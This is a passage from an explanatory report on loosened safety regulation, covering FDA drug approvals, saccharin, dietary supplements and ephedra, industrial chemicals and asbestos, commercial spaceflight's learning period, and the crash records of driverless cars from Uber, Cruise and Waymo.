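Companies have little reason to hurry these trials, since they can sell the drug in the meantime and a failed trial may end its sales. Tibau and colleagues found that, among uses that reached regular approval, those that lengthened life took a median of 2.2 years and the rest took 3.7. For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that uses that lengthened life spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, while those that didn't spent 36. Patients therefore had more time to take the drugs that did not lengthen life.

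The FDA's check was much weaker than the FAA's running count of engine shutdowns, because the FDA had to wait years for a company-run trial and then fight the company if the result was bad.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report on their progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw an approval by a quicker procedure. Decent evidence supports the trial requirement. In Tibau and colleagues' study, drug uses whose confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to win regular approval, against 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start trials sooner for drugs they already expect to succeed, so the rule alone will probably not halve the wait. It also would not have prevented Makena's long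 stay on the market.

It is too early to judge the law. The FDA was already withdrawing approvals faster, and AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for uses approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. But *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. The law also covers only accelerated approvals. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular ones for wider uses that relied on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, and regular approval does not automatically require a later trial.

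### One trial instead of two

Since 2025 the FDA has loosened its approach again. In June of that year it announced vouchers for drugs that served national priorities, promising some companies a decision within one or two months instead of ten or twelve. Some vouchers went to companies that had agreed price cuts with the White House. In early 2026 the agency's leaders changed the normal requirement for a new drug from two main trials to one, backed by other evidence.

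The one-trial standard partly reflects existing practice. A 1997 law already allowed the FDA to accept a single trial with supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies per drug had been one since 2017. One large, well-run trial can be better evidence than two small ones, but a company that runs only one cannot show that the result holds up in a second group of patients.

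The agency's own leaders proposed both changes. Small biotechnology companies, their investors and patients with rare diseases had pressed for more flexible standards for years. In October 2026, the FDA published a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, and one analyst thought it would leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

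Officials also want trials in people to begin sooner, and in September 2026 the agency launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to help make that happen (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). Its supporters worry that the United States is losing clinical trials to China (Bilodeau, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, 2026). Chaplin made much the same argument about France when he asked Parliament to loosen the rules on motor cars.

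The main difference from 1992 is staff. Congress sped up reviews then by paying for more reviewers, whereas the FDA lost a large part of its workforce in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Sara Brenner is acting commissioner for at least the second time, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

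## What followed when Congress limited regulators on saccharin, supplements and industrial chemicals?

When Congress hurried the FDA's drug reviews in 1992, it also paid for more reviewers. In other cases it simply limited what a regulator could do after a campaign by the firms concerned, as it did for the sweetener saccharin in 1977 and dietary supplements in 1994. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, is slightly different because industry weakened the bill while Congress was still writing it, so there was no stricter federal law to loosen.

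### Saccharin

Since 1958, American law has required the maker of a new food additive to prove that the additive is safe. A provision called the Delaney clause forbids any additive that causes cancer when people or animals eat it, however small the risk.

The FDA announced on 9 March 1977 that it would ban saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, according to American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025). Saccharin had been on sale since about 1900 and was the only artificial sweetener left after the FDA banned cyclamate in 1969, also over cancer. Dieters, people with diabetes and makers of diet food and drink were furious. The makers' trade group, the Calorie Control Council, ran advertisements against the ban.

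Opponents pointed out that the rats had eaten as much saccharin as a person would get from 800 cans of diet soda a day. Toxicologists use such large doses because a small study could easily miss a rare cancer. If a normal dose gave cancer to one animal in 1,000, a test on 100 animals would have only about a 10 percent chance of producing even one case, yet the same risk could cause many thousands of cases across a whole country. The FDA estimated that one diet drink a day for life might give bladder cancer to as many as 4 people in 10,000. If all 215 million Americans had drunk one a day, that would have meant up to about 1,200 extra cases a year.

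Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* in November 1977. It barred the FDA from acting against saccharin for 18 months, ordered studies of the sweetener, and required every product containing it to carry a warning that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". Congress then repeatedly renewed the moratorium.

Research continued throughout. In 1980 the National Cancer Institute compared about 3,000 people who had bladder cancer with 5,800 who did not, and found no overall increase in risk among people who used artificial sweeteners. Laboratory scientists also worked out why saccharin caused tumours in rats. *Saccharin and cancer* explains that rat urine is unusually alkaline and rich in protein and calcium phosphate. In male rats, large amounts of saccharin combine with these to form tiny crystals, which damage the lining of the bladder. The bladder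 grows new cells to repair the damage, and over many months this constant growth leads to tumours. Unlike most carcinogens, saccharin does not damage DNA. The World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded in 1999 that human urine was too different for this to happen in people, according to OEHHA, California's agency for assessing chemical hazards.

The US government listed saccharin as a likely carcinogen in 1981. The Calorie Control Council asked for saccharin to be removed from the list in 1997, as the National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens* records, and the programme removed it in May 2000. Kenneth Olden, whose institute publishes the list, still called the original listing "a prudent, protective step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. Congress ended the warning label later that year.

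In 1997 the programme's own scientific advisers had voted 4 to 3 against removing saccharin from the list. The consumer group CSPI argued in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that saccharin had caused tumours in other organs and that the National Cancer Institute's study had linked it with bladder cancer. That link appeared only in some subgroups, such as the heaviest users, and studies that split people into many groups often find a few such links by chance. By 2010 the institute held that human studies had shown no consistent evidence of a link, according to AFP's *US removes saccharin from hazards list* (2010).

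Congress turned out to be right to loosen the rules on saccharin. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found four that were genuine, including saccharin. The history of cyclamate suggests that a saccharin ban could have stayed in place even after the evidence changed. Later reviews found that cyclamate probably does not cause cancer, and Europe allows it, but it is still illegal in American food.

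Congress was also lucky, because in 1977 nobody knew how the rat tumours arose, and members were responding more to angry letters than to science. If the risk had been real, a label would have been weak protection. But Congress kept the question open and warned the public in the meantime.

### Dietary supplements

The FDA had wanted tighter control of vitamins and herbal products for decades. It tried to restrict high-strength vitamins in the 1970s, but Congress stopped it in 1976. The agency had more reason to worry after 1989, when contaminated batches of the supplement L-tryptophan caused a painful muscle and blood disorder in more than 1,500 Americans and killed more than 30. In the early 1990s David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, planned stricter rules on what labels could claim.

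Supplement makers responded with an effective campaign. Sports Illustrated's *The FDA's Burden* (2009) describes a commercial in which FDA agents handcuffed the actor Mel Gibson for possessing vitamins, though nobody had proposed arresting people for that. According to the Council for Responsible Nutrition's *USA Regulatory Story* (2021), an industry account, millions of people signed petitions and hundreds of thousands contacted their members of Congress. Senators Orrin Hatch, a Republican, and Tom Harkin, a Democrat, led the effort. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act became law in October 1994, after a unanimous vote in the last hours of the session, according to the trade magazine Natural Products Insider.

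The Act reversed the burden of proof. The FDA had been treating some supplement ingredients as food additives, which makers had to show were safe. The Act took them out of that category. A company could now sell any ingredient already on the market without seeking approval. To sell a new one, it only had to notify the FDA 75 days ahead and explain why it thought the ingredient was safe. To remove a product, the FDA had to prove that it carried a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. In Nutritional Outlook, an industry representative praised the law for assuming that most products are safe and leaving the agency to prove otherwise. But companies did not have to tell the FDA when customers reported injuries, so the agency lacked the best evidence for proving a product unsafe.

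### Ephedra

Ephedra is a plant whose natural stimulants raise blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold it for energy and weight loss. The FDA started receiving reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the mid-1990s, and in June 1997 it proposed limiting the dose. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said in 1999 that the FDA had too little evidence for its proposed limits. The FDA withdrew most of the proposal the next year.

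In 2002 it emerged that Metabolife, the largest seller of ephedra supplements, had received more than 13,000 complaints without passing them on to the FDA. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke. The FDA then banned ephedra supplements from April 2004, the first time it had banned an ingredient under the 1994 law. A manufacturer sued, and an appeals court upheld the ban only in August 2006.

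Almost seven years passed between the first proposal and the ban on ephedra, a product with little benefit. A review by RAND, a research institute, found that people taking ephedra lost about two pounds a month more than people taking a placebo, and were two to three times as likely to have side effects such as palpitations.

The number of people ephedra killed is hard to determine. The FDA had reports of 155 deaths by the time of the ban, but some of these people would have had heart attacks anyway. RAND's reviewers looked for cases in which the person had taken ephedra within the previous day and doctors had ruled out other causes. They found two deaths, four heart attacks and nine strokes. These counts are probably far too low, because most of the reports lacked the records needed to rule anything out. The true number of deaths is probably between two and 155.

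The ban helped cut calls about ephedra to American poison centres from more than 10,000 in 2002 to fewer than 200 in 2013, though some of that fall came from publicity after Bechler's death. A ban in 1997 would probably have prevented most of the calls and some of the deaths.

### Was the 1994 law harmful overall?

Defenders of the law called ephedra an outlier. *Stomaching the Burden of Dietary Supplement Safety* (2005) quotes John Dingell, a long-serving member of the House, rejecting that claim and saying the industry knew better. The best later evidence comes from Andrew Geller of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and colleagues, who examined records from 63 hospitals for 2004 to 2013. They estimated in 2015 that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year, and that about 2,150 of them are hospitalized. Weight-loss and energy products were the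 main cause of heart symptoms among these patients, even though ephedra was already illegal.

Supplements lead to roughly one emergency room visit a year for every 7,000 users, a modest rate for products that about half the population uses. About a fifth of the visits involved small children who had swallowed pills unsupervised, and many older patients had choked on large tablets. Stricter safety testing would have prevented few of those cases. But the count includes only cases that doctors recognise, and they would rarely connect slow liver or kidney damage with a herbal capsule.

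The law was harmful in the case of ephedra. Whether it did harm through most other supplements is unknown, largely because it gave nobody a reason to find out. Americans now have far more choice, with perhaps 50,000 or more products on sale compared with about 4,000 in 1994. But the benefit is smaller than the campaign for the law suggested, because ordinary vitamins were never likely to disappear from the shops. Even without the law, the FDA might have struggled to stop ephedra quickly, since its old powers were weaker than they looked. Two appeals courts had ruled in 1993 that it could not treat a capsule of a single plant oil as a food additive.

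In 2006, Congress corrected one fault by requiring companies to report serious injuries to the FDA. Dozens of people might have lived if the original law had included this requirement.

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk. Industry had a large part in drafting the law. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, the EPA's first head of chemicals joked that industry had written the law and that it ought to bear the name of a DuPont executive, who had gone over the draft line by line.

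Two features of the law mattered most. It let more than 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on sale without review (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, who work at a law firm that advises chemical companies). And to restrict one of them, the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with the risk. Before requiring a company to test a chemical, the agency usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA in advance, but about 85 percent of the notices contained no health data.

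By 2016 the EPA had required tests on just over 200 of the older chemicals, about 0.3 percent, according to EcoWatch's *Battle Lines Are Drawn* (2016). The agency had banned or restricted only five.

One of the five was asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades after a person breathes it in. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products that contained it. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the ban. It held that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures such as labels or partial bans. By the EPA's own estimates, some parts of the ban were very expensive:

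| Part of the ban | Cost | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.3 | $14–54 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.3 | $72–106 million |
| Whole ban | $450–800 million | 148–202 | $2–5 million |

The judges remarked that more Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks than the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save, which was a fair criticism of those three bans. But the ban as a whole was reasonable value, because replacing asbestos in brakes and similar parts would have saved most of the lives. The court rejected that part too, mainly because the EPA had not studied whether cars would stop as well with asbestos-free brakes. The EPA had also counted only 13 years of benefits, a short period for a disease that takes decades to appear.

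The ruling probably did more harm by discouraging bans on other chemicals than by keeping asbestos in use. Lawsuits from injured workers were already driving manufacturers away from asbestos, and American use fell from about 41,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 1,000 in 2010. But Rothschild (2024), a legal scholar, finds that the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the Act after the ruling. The agency had little hope of banning other chemicals when ten years of work had failed to support a ban on one of the best-understood carcinogens.

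PFOA, which DuPont used for decades to make Teflon in West Virginia, was one of the older chemicals that the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act left in use. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle a case in which the EPA accused it of withholding information, including a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. Researchers then studied about 69,000 people who had drunk contaminated water near the plant, and by 2012 they had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. A law that required testing would very likely have revealed some of these dangers sooner.

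The Act therefore did more harm than a law requiring companies to test their products would have, though nobody can say how many people it harmed. Most of the 62,000 chemicals may be safe, but after forty years the EPA still could not tell which ones were unsafe.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens to a product when nobody knows whether it is safe. If the maker must prove safety, the product stays off the market, but if the regulator must prove harm, it stays on sale. The first rule wrongly keeps some products off the market, such as cyclamate, and the second leaves some harmful ones on sale, such as ephedra.

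The burden of proof also affects whether anyone investigates a product's safety. A company that must prove safety before it can sell has a strong reason to pay for tests. When the regulator must prove harm instead, the company does better if the tests never happen, just as Metabolife gained nothing by passing on the complaints it received.

Congress also stopped the regulator from acting on saccharin, yet the research got done. The law ordered studies, but the warning label may have mattered as much. It reduced saccharin sales and helped rival sweeteners, according to The Independent's *Saccharin taken off list of agents causing cancer*. Makers could remove the warning only by showing that the rat tumour findings did not apply to people, so they had a strong incentive to get the science settled. The supplements law gave companies no such incentive.

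The evidence was also better for saccharin. Millions of people had used this single substance for 75 years and others had not, so researchers could compare the two groups. Supplements and industrial chemicals come in tens of thousands of kinds, often in mixtures, and people seldom know which chemicals they have been exposed to.

Putting the burden on makers also has drawbacks. Tests are expensive, and small firms may drop useful products rather than pay for testing. But the European Union has done it on a large scale. Since 2007 it has required companies to supply safety data on chemicals, including old ones, that they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. By 2018 companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Many of the files had gaps, but European regulators at least have something to check.

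### The 2016 reform and the attempt to undo it

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test, told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing older chemicals. It also required the EPA to reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone could sell it. The chemical industry helped negotiate the reform, according to *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019) by its trade association, the American Chemistry Council. The industry did so partly because the new law overrode some state rules on chemicals that the EPA had reviewed. Much of the opposition came from state officials, who wanted to keep their own stricter limits.

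In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the last type of asbestos still in use and 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that has killed at least 85 Americans since 1980. It allowed the other 13 uses under strict controls (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The Fifth Circuit threw out the methylene chloride rule in September 2026, finding the EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and short of substantial evidence (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). The EPA can try again, but the court, which stopped the agency's earlier asbestos ban in 1991, is again demanding more proof than the agency had. It heard a challenge to the new asbestos ban in June 2026.

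Trade associations for chemical companies have also been pressing Congress to change the law to speed up reviews of new chemicals, and in January 2026 House Republicans published a draft bill that would do so. Supporters argued that faster approval would help American firms compete with China, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Republicans Want to Make It Easier for Companies to Use New Chemicals*. The complaint about slow reviews has some merit, since delays can keep safer chemicals off the market as well as more dangerous ones.

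Besides speeding up the process, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft* (2026) would require the EPA to show that harm was "more likely than not" to occur before finding that a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA could not restrict a chemical on that ground if it had a one-in-three chance of causing serious harm. For a new chemical with little data, the agency could seldom show even that much. This would move the burden of proof back towards the regulator, as in 1976.

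Congress put off the changes before the November 2026 elections, and Democrats then won both chambers. The fees that help pay for the EPA's reviews expire on 11 December. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew them but is unlikely to make more substantive changes to the law.

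## What do passenger spaceflight and driverless cars show so far?

The 1994 supplements law left the FDA unable to act against a product until it could prove harm. Ten years later Congress similarly barred the FAA from making most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft, and that bar is still in force. Some American states also regulated driverless cars lightly. Those cars have since covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, while private American spacecraft had carried people only 51 times by May 2025.

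### Spaceflight's learning period

In 2004 SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane built by Scaled Composites, made the first private crewed flight into space. Later that year Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on such craft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. Supporters call this the learning period. According to the trade news site SpaceNews, companies would gain flight experience that regulators would draw on when they wrote rules.

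The FAA still protects people on the ground. It also requires trained crews, life support and fire suppression, and a successful test flight before any passenger goes up, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*. It doesn't certify that a spacecraft is safe to ride in, and companies must tell passengers so in writing, along with the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record. The main exception lets the FAA make a rule about a design feature or practice that has caused or nearly caused a death or serious injury.

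The bar was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to 2015 and then to September 2023 because companies had flown so little. After a few more short extensions, Congress voted in December 2024 to extend it to 1 January 2028.

By then the original reason had weakened. GAO, the congressional auditor, counted 12 commercial operations with people aboard in 2023, up from one in 2020. The FAA said it was ready to start writing rules, and the research institute RAND recommended in 2023 that Congress let the learning period lapse. But the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) reports that every operator on the FAA's advisory committee wanted to keep it. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the industry's designs before better ones appeared, and said launch licensing had already overwhelmed the FAA's staff.

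The worry about freezing designs is reasonable, since a capsule on a rocket and a winged craft dropped from an aircraft have little in common. The FAA responded by writing rules that set a safety result and leave the design to the company. The operators' other arguments are weaker. Some feared that rules would force them to reveal trade secrets, but RAND found no quantifiable evidence of this. RAND also found no sign that the bar itself had helped companies develop voluntary standards. The advisory committee, which opposed ending the bar, called the industry's use of published standards "minimal" and said the industry would be ready for rules only when flights were routine, which "could take decades".

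Even if Congress lets the bar expire, rules will take time. The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years from convening an expert committee to publishing a final rule. Meanwhile, the government is loosening rules that protect the public from launches. In November 2026, the Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced three proposals on matters such as when an operator must abort a flight, and an overhaul of launch licensing in 2027.

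### The SpaceShipTwo accident

The only death so far came on a test flight. SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, had tail booms that swung upwards to slow the craft during re-entry. The co-pilot was supposed to unlock them at Mach 1.4, but on 31 October 2014 he unlocked them at about Mach 0.8. At that speed the air pushed the booms up with more force than their motors could resist, and the craft broke apart about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

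According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, the craft broke up because Scaled had not protected it against a single human error. The company's engineers knew that unlocking early would be catastrophic, but they had written about the danger only in an email and a slide presentation, more than three years earlier. The pilots' handbook didn't mention it, and nobody had told the FAA.

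An FAA rule should have exposed the problem. It required companies applying for a test permit to analyse hazards, including those from human error. In July 2013 the FAA published a waiver that excused Scaled from doing this for software and human error, on the grounds that it would not endanger the public (FAA, 2013). Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015) reports that Scaled had not asked for the waiver. FAA staff told investigators that their managers had cut any questions to the company that were not about public safety. They also felt "political pressure" to finish each review within the legal limit of 120 days, according to SpaceNews.

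A full analysis might have missed the danger too, since the FAA had already accepted an application that left out pilot error. But the managers removed the staff's questions because the office's job was to protect the public, not the crew. The law sets that limit, so it is partly to blame. Virgin Galactic adopted a cheap remedy, fitting later craft with a device that stops the crew from unlocking the booms too early.

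Alsbury's death allowed the FAA to make a rule despite the bar, but the agency made none. The NTSB hadn't asked for one, and most of its ten recommendations were for better guidance and communication.

### Too few flights to judge

Of the 51 flights, 36 were suborbital, meaning they did not circle the earth. One of those 36 ended in disaster, a rate of 2.8 percent. With so few flights, the true risk could be anywhere from about one in 1,400 to one in seven. None of the 15 or so orbital flights ended in a death, but a spacecraft with a one in ten chance of killing its crew on each flight would still have about a one in five chance of completing 15 flights without a death.

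NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show by calculation that the chance of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. Confirming that figure from experience would take about 800 flights without a loss, or some 67 years at the 2023 pace. The safety record of orbital flights may also owe something to NASA, which checks the design of the craft it hires, work that the FAA could not do.

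The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the learning period has worked. The FAA had similarly few crashes to learn from when it let twin-engined airliners fly further from land, but it could count engine shutdowns. Spaceflight has no equivalent measure. Companies are reluctant to share reports of mishaps with rivals, and the law that protects airlines' voluntary safety reports from disclosure doesn't cover theirs. After 2014 the NTSB criticised the FAA's database of spaceflight mishaps as incomplete. The learning period was meant to give regulators experience to learn from, but Congress didn't require companies to record and share it in a useful form.

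### Uber and the death in Tempe

Arizona took a similarly open approach to driverless cars. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing, and the state required no special permit. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a $150 testing permit. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed them.

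On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on an employee in the driver's seat to step in. The employee was streaming a television programme on her phone. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two employees in each car.

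The NTSB mainly blamed the employee's inattention, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, because the state required trained test drivers, insurance and crash reports but didn't examine the software. The permit process would still have given officials some records to review and a chance to refuse the application.

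Arizona's policy also let in Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's figures imply that by June 2026 its cars had been in about eight fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in Phoenix than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Not all of that reduction can be credited to Arizona's lack of a permit requirement, because Waymo started in San Francisco only two years later, under California's stricter system, and has driven nearly as far there.

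### One vote in San Francisco, two companies

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Until then Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver aboard.

City officials objected. The fire department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, and transport officials wanted a gradual expansion with more data on cars that stopped in traffic. The commissioners rejected the gradual approach. One of the three who voted for the expansion had been a lawyer at Cruise, which is a reason for suspicion but does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor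 Vehicles, which issues operating permits, asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met the department the next day. Officials said Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

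The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, fined Cruise $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise also admitted in a criminal settlement that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

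Waymo kept its permit and grew. The two companies had won the same freedom on the same day in the same city, so the loosened rule can't explain why they ended so differently. The commissioners had little chance of telling the two apart by their crash rates, because Cruise had published favourable comparisons of its cars with human drivers. The woman was injured partly through bad luck, because a human driver had hit her first. Cruise lost its permit mainly because of how its software responded and because the company stayed silent. California could act within 22 days because it had kept the power to suspend permits when it loosened the limits on where and when the cars could operate, whereas the FDA needed almost seven years to remove ephedra from the market.

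### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance. Its published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
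|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |

Waymo did the calculation itself, but from crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes a list of the reports so that others can check. The figure for human drivers takes more judgement to estimate. Waymo starts with police records, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the count of injury crashes involving human drivers, because about a third are never reported to the police, though that share may vary between cities. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results may not carry over to other places.

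The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Its researchers examined the 736 crashes on public roads that companies reported between 2021 and 2024 in which the automation was engaged. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of that kind without a human driver over about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

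The institute's result was weaker in San Francisco, at 35 percent. In Austin, Waymo did 4 percent worse than human drivers, though over few miles. The study isn't fully independent, since it used Waymo's mileage figures and Waymo's page quotes an institute executive under the heading of research partners. Still, two different methods indicate that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people. Deaths are too rare to support a separate conclusion. American drivers cause about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only three or four over the distance Waymo has driven.

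Waymo's injury record justifies the looser rules, at least on the roads it uses. These figures don't cover the fire department's complaint, because a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it doesn't count as a crash.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) that a national law on driverless cars would have saved many lives. They note that more than 278,000 Americans died on the roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass one. They use the episode to argue for limiting state laws on AI.

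The law could not have saved many lives by 2024, though delay will do more harm as the cars spread. If Waymo had driven ten times as far by then, its cars would have replaced about 500 million miles of human driving, in which roughly six people would have died. Uber's software also shows that not every company had a car worth hurrying onto the road in 2018.

### What the crash reports made visible

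California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes since 2014, and NHTSA has done so nationally since 2021. The federal order covered crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company could not avoid reporting by having its system switch off just before the crash. Without these reports, nobody outside Waymo could have checked its results, and NHTSA could not have fined Cruise for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

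The reports also have a serious gap because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo voluntarily supplies its driverless mileage. The institute found 50 Cruise crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but without Cruise's mileage it can't say whether Cruise was safer than a human driver.

In April 2025 NHTSA loosened the order, effective from June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). The agency raised the threshold for minor damage too. Previously, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. Most of these changes did little harm, since the institute's researchers had needed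 to remove hundreds of duplicate records and many trivial incidents before they could use the data.

NHTSA also extended its exemption programme for automated vehicles, which had covered only imports, to cars built in the United States. Federal standards are written for vehicles with human drivers, so one without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption to use public roads. In August 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, became the first to receive an exemption for an American-built vehicle.

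Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reported that an earlier version of the reporting order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. The order was still in force in 2026, and NHTSA asked for comments on extending the data collection. Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reports remain essential to oversight. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in July that the present system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every company to report its miles would fix the biggest gap and cost little, since a taxi company already knows how far its cars have driven.

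## How often do early rules prove needless, and how good are industry's forecasts of their cost?

Critics of regulation have collected dozens of examples of needless safety rules. But nobody has a full list of early rules, so we can't calculate what share of them proved needless.

The best check on the examples is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). They searched for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them from four works. For each case they looked first for conclusions from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, then in journal articles. They usually declined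 to call a case a false positive when expert panels disagreed about it.

The full list appears in the 2013 update by Hansen and Tickner:

| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, cyclamate |
| No rule was ever made | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
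| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, corn leaf blight |

Acid rain, ozone loss and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer are all real, though critics had listed them as examples of overreaction. Critics also complained about a ban on nitrites, but American regulators never imposed one. They made meat processors use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, and the amount left in cured meat fell to about a fifth of its earlier level.

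### Why only four cases counted

The 67 percent confidence threshold keeps many cases out of the false-positive group. If ten rules each had a 60 percent chance of being needless, about six of them would be, but this method would class all ten as undecided.

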